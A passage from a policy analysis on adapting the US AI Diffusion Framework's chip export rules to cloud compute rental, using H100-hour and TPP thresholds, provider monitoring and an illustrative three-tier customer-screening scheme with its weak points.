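A third could use them all in a week, if a provider had enough chips free:

| H100s rented | Period | H100-hours | Combined TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 365 days | 6.66 million | 12.0 million |
| 6,935 | 40 days | 6.66 million | 109.8 million |
| 39,629 | 7 days | 6.66 million | 627.4 million |

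All three customers can perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a tenth of 10^26, if they train with 16-bit numbers at 40% of the advertised speed. A limit on total operations would treat the first two customers as equal, while a limit on TPP would treat the second as nine times the size of the first.

The better measure depends on the danger. A customer's total compute for the year matters more for training, because it limits how capable a model the customer can produce. TPP matters more for running finished models, because it limits how many copies can work at once. The yearly total is almost irrelevant to the risk that someone will use thousands of AI agents to attack computer networks over a weekend.

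Heim and colleagues recommended measuring both total operations and computing speed, partly because a customer could train a model in stages, switching providers before reaching the limit on total operations. Each provider would see a modest total, but could tell from the speed that the customer was working on a very large scale.

Chip sellers face less of this difficulty. A buyer who has spent millions of dollars on chips has a strong reason to keep them in use, so the number sold is a fair guide to how much computing power the buyer will use.

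### What a provider can see and stop

A cloud provider can monitor a customer's use for as long as the contract lasts, whereas a chip seller sees only a delivery and perhaps a signed certificate. One weakness of the Framework's small-purchase exception was that it relied on the customer's own count. A cloud provider can instead use the number of chips and hours on which it bases its bills, which Heim and colleagues judged customers would find very difficult or impossible to falsify.

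A provider can act on what it sees. Egan and Heim pointed out that no one can recall an exported chip, but a provider can shut off access at any time. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese companies' use of US cloud services and preferred monitoring with targeted restrictions. A provider can also take milder steps, such as reducing the number of chips a customer can use until the customer answers its questions.

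Cutting off a customer helps only if the provider acts in time. If the provider reviews accounts every 30 days, the customer's 40-day job will be three-quarters finished at the first review. Once the customer has copied out a trained model, ending its access won't undo the training. The main check therefore has to come when the customer books the chips. Egan and Heim thought this was practical because customers usually negotiate such large orders with a sales team well in advance.

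Providers know much less about what customers do with the chips. The number of chip-hours sets an upper limit on the size of a training run, but the customer may have used many of them for experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. A customer that used 10^26 operations in total might therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25, well below the Framework's threshold.

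Software may help tell uses apart without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues described classifiers that used technical records of how the chips behaved to identify which of ten types of AI model a job involved, with 95% accuracy. The researchers who built them had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, so the accuracy would probably be lower in a commercial data center. Even at 95%, a provider that classified 2,000 jobs would get about 100 wrong. That might be acceptable if the provider followed up by asking the customer about the job, but not if it automatically reported the job to the government.

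### Resellers and customers with several providers

BIS tried to exclude resale from the small-purchase exception. Cloud providers could not easily do the same, because reselling is an ordinary part of their business and capacity can change hands without a shipment. A reseller renting 5,000 H100s might have 500 customers using ten each or a single customer using them all, and the provider's bill would be the same either way.

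Egan and Heim wanted providers to look into the companies to which a large customer sublet its capacity. Under the proposed 2024 rule, a US provider would have had to ensure that its foreign resellers ran their own identity checks. A provider that knew a reseller had not corrected a failure would have had 30 days to end the relationship. These checks would have helped identify the reseller's customers, but the reseller would not have had to report how much each one rented.

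Adding up what one customer gets from several companies is also harder with cloud services than with chips. BIS could have compared the certificates that chip sellers sent it, but no office collects equivalent records for cloud customers.

US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by spreading their money over several accounts or days, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim expected cloud customers to try the same thing. They suggested that providers share information, possibly through private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The companies would still have to add up each shared customer's use and, as competitors, would need assurance that the exchange did not break antitrust law.

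Heim and colleagues were fairly optimistic that large training runs would be hard to divide. They reasoned that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if a regulator set a threshold just above current models, a developer would have to find more than ten large providers to train the next generation unnoticed. That is true of a run ten times the threshold, but a run 50% above it would need only two providers. Dividing the work would also slow training far more than it would hinder a customer who only runs finished models.

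### Features that transfer well

The Framework's lightest tier would suit cloud customers. Each thorough check costs money, and most customers rent too little computing power to train or run anything dangerous on a large scale. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime. They suggested light identity checks for all cloud customers and full checks only above a compute threshold. However, a light tier makes sense only for dangers that grow with computing power, which excludes email fraud because it needs very little.

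Tiered requirements would probably work better in the cloud than in the Framework, where each seller knew only about its own sales. A cloud provider can tie each tier to a running count of the customer's compute use. It can warn a growing customer weeks ahead, which gives the customer time to complete the next check without losing access.

The third feature worth keeping is validated status, which buyers earn through verification. It would help cloud customers even more than chip buyers, because a cloud customer's computing needs can double overnight and reviewing each increase separately would be impractical.

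Verification would have to cover different things for cloud customers. BIS had detailed requirements for guards and windows, but a cloud customer doesn't control the building, so a provider would look at who owns the customer, what it plans to do, and how well it protects its accounts and models. The status should also expire, because companies change owners and plans. The rule proposed in 2024 would have required customers to report new owners and providers to recheck customers' information periodically.

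### Features that need changes

A yearly limit on the number of chips received, like the one for small purchases, does not work for rented chips. If a company rents 1,000 H100s in March, returns them, and rents another 1,000 in October, it is unclear whether the company has received 1,000 or 2,000. It never had more than 1,000 at once, and it may have used them for only a few weeks.

Counting chip-hours over any 365 days would solve this, and a provider's billing system could calculate the moving total every day.

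TPP is still a convenient unit, but a limit on total use would have to multiply it by time. An H100 rented for an hour counts as 15,832 TPP-hours. Under the same assumptions as before, 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 trillion TPP-hours, or 70 million H100-hours.

Such conversions depend heavily on their assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. Using the 16-bit speed of the faster H100 version, the same run at the same utilization would take only about 38,000. A regulator should therefore write its limits in TPP and TPP-hours, which a provider can calculate exactly, and use operations only to decide how high to set those limits.

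### Features that transfer badly

The country allocation is the feature least suited to the cloud. It was meant to reduce the risk of diversion, but renting chips doesn't move them to the customer's country. If a Polish company rents 2,000 H100s in a Norwegian data center, counting them against Poland would not make them less likely to be diverted, and a count based on the data center's location would have nothing to do with the customer.

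A national total of rented compute would also change constantly. BIS could have added up licenses a few times a week, but to track rentals it would need live figures from every provider. If Brazilian customers were using 49,000 H100s out of a limit of 50,000, a hospital that needed 2,000 more could not rent them. It might be able to the next day, if a startup finished a job and freed 10,000. The hospital's access would depend on when another customer's job ended, even though neither customer had become more or less dangerous.

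The percentage limits for universal validated status have the same flaw, because they depend on where the chips are, but a customer can rent those chips from almost anywhere.

### An illustrative three-tier scheme

The features that transfer could form a scheme like the one below. The levels are only examples. A customer would move up as soon as it exceeded either limit for its tier:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
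|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents at any one time | Up to 500 | Up to 5,000 | More than 5,000 |
| H100-hours in any 365 days | Up to 2 million | Up to 20 million | More than 20 million |
| What the provider does | Keeps billing records and compares the customer's name with US blacklists | Also verifies the customer's identity and owners, and asks what the chips are for | Also investigates the customer's funding and security, and notifies the government ten working days before access begins |
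| How long the check lasts | No expiry | Two years | One year, up to an agreed number of chips |

The provider would count all accounts with the same ultimate parent as one customer, as BIS did for the Framework's small-purchase exception. It would send warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of each chip-hour limit. Resellers would have to name any customer who exceeded the tier 1 limits. No tier would have a ceiling, though the government could stop a particular tier 3 project if it found a specific reason to.

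The levels have some logic. The tier 1 limit of 500 H100s equals 7.9 million TPP, which is below the remote-access rule's threshold of 12 million, so a provider would know who owned any customer large enough to exceed that threshold by itself. The tier 2 limit of 20 million H100-hours allows about 2.9 × 10^25 operations, so a provider would investigate a developer well before it reached 10^26.

Suppose a translation company runs its AI model on 300 H100s all year. It starts in tier 1 and uses 7,200 H100-hours a day. The provider sends the first warning on day 139 and the second on day 223. On day 278, the company passes 2 million H100-hours and enters tier 2. By then it has had more than four months since the first warning to prove its identity, so its service continues without a break.

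Suppose a startup wants 6,935 H100s for 40 days to train a model. The total of 6.66 million H100-hours would fit in tier 2, but the startup needs more than 5,000 chips at once, so it enters tier 3 when it books them. The ten working days of notice would delay the 40-day project by two weeks. If the startup already had approval for up to 7,000 chips, it could begin immediately.

### Weak points of the scheme

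The startup could avoid tier 3 by renting 4,900 H100s for 57 days. The same training would finish 17 days later, only slightly more than the time saved by skipping the notice period. The provider would still have verified the startup's identity under tier 2. A customer that kept 4,900 chips for longer would reach the chip-hour limit, but not until day 171.

Using several providers would be more effective. The startup could split its order equally between two and stay in tier 2 at both. With 14, it could rent about 495 chips from each and stay in tier 1 everywhere. Training a model across 14 providers would be slow and awkward, but running thousands of copies of a finished model would be much easier. The scheme therefore needs some way to combine providers' records. Without one, it is weakest against misuse of finished models.

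The limit on chip-hours would also catch many harmless customers. The translation company has done nothing unusual, and its use has not changed since the first day. An identity check is a small burden for an established business, but a provider with thousands of such customers would spend a lot of staff time on the checks. A higher limit would save that time but would let more small training runs through unchecked.

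If only the United States adopted the scheme, customers who disliked the checks could move to foreign providers. Egan and Heim warned that this could weaken the US cloud industry and leave the government knowing less about who was using large amounts of compute. Foreign providers still need advanced chips, so the United States could make its chip exports conditional on similar checks, but that would bring back some of the conflict with other governments that the Framework caused.

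Providers might not do the checks properly either, since they would lose business by turning customers away. Egan and Heim noted that banks largely ignored US reporting rules from 1972 until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. A regulator would need to inspect providers and punish serious failures from the start.

Some of the largest users of compute own their data centers, so they would not be cloud customers. Others have close financial ties to their providers, and both sides would gain from ignoring a limit. For these companies, Heim and colleagues suggested whistleblower protections, outside reporting and possibly direct government inspections. Such oversight would be more like the Framework's rules for validated data centers than like a cloud provider screening its customers.
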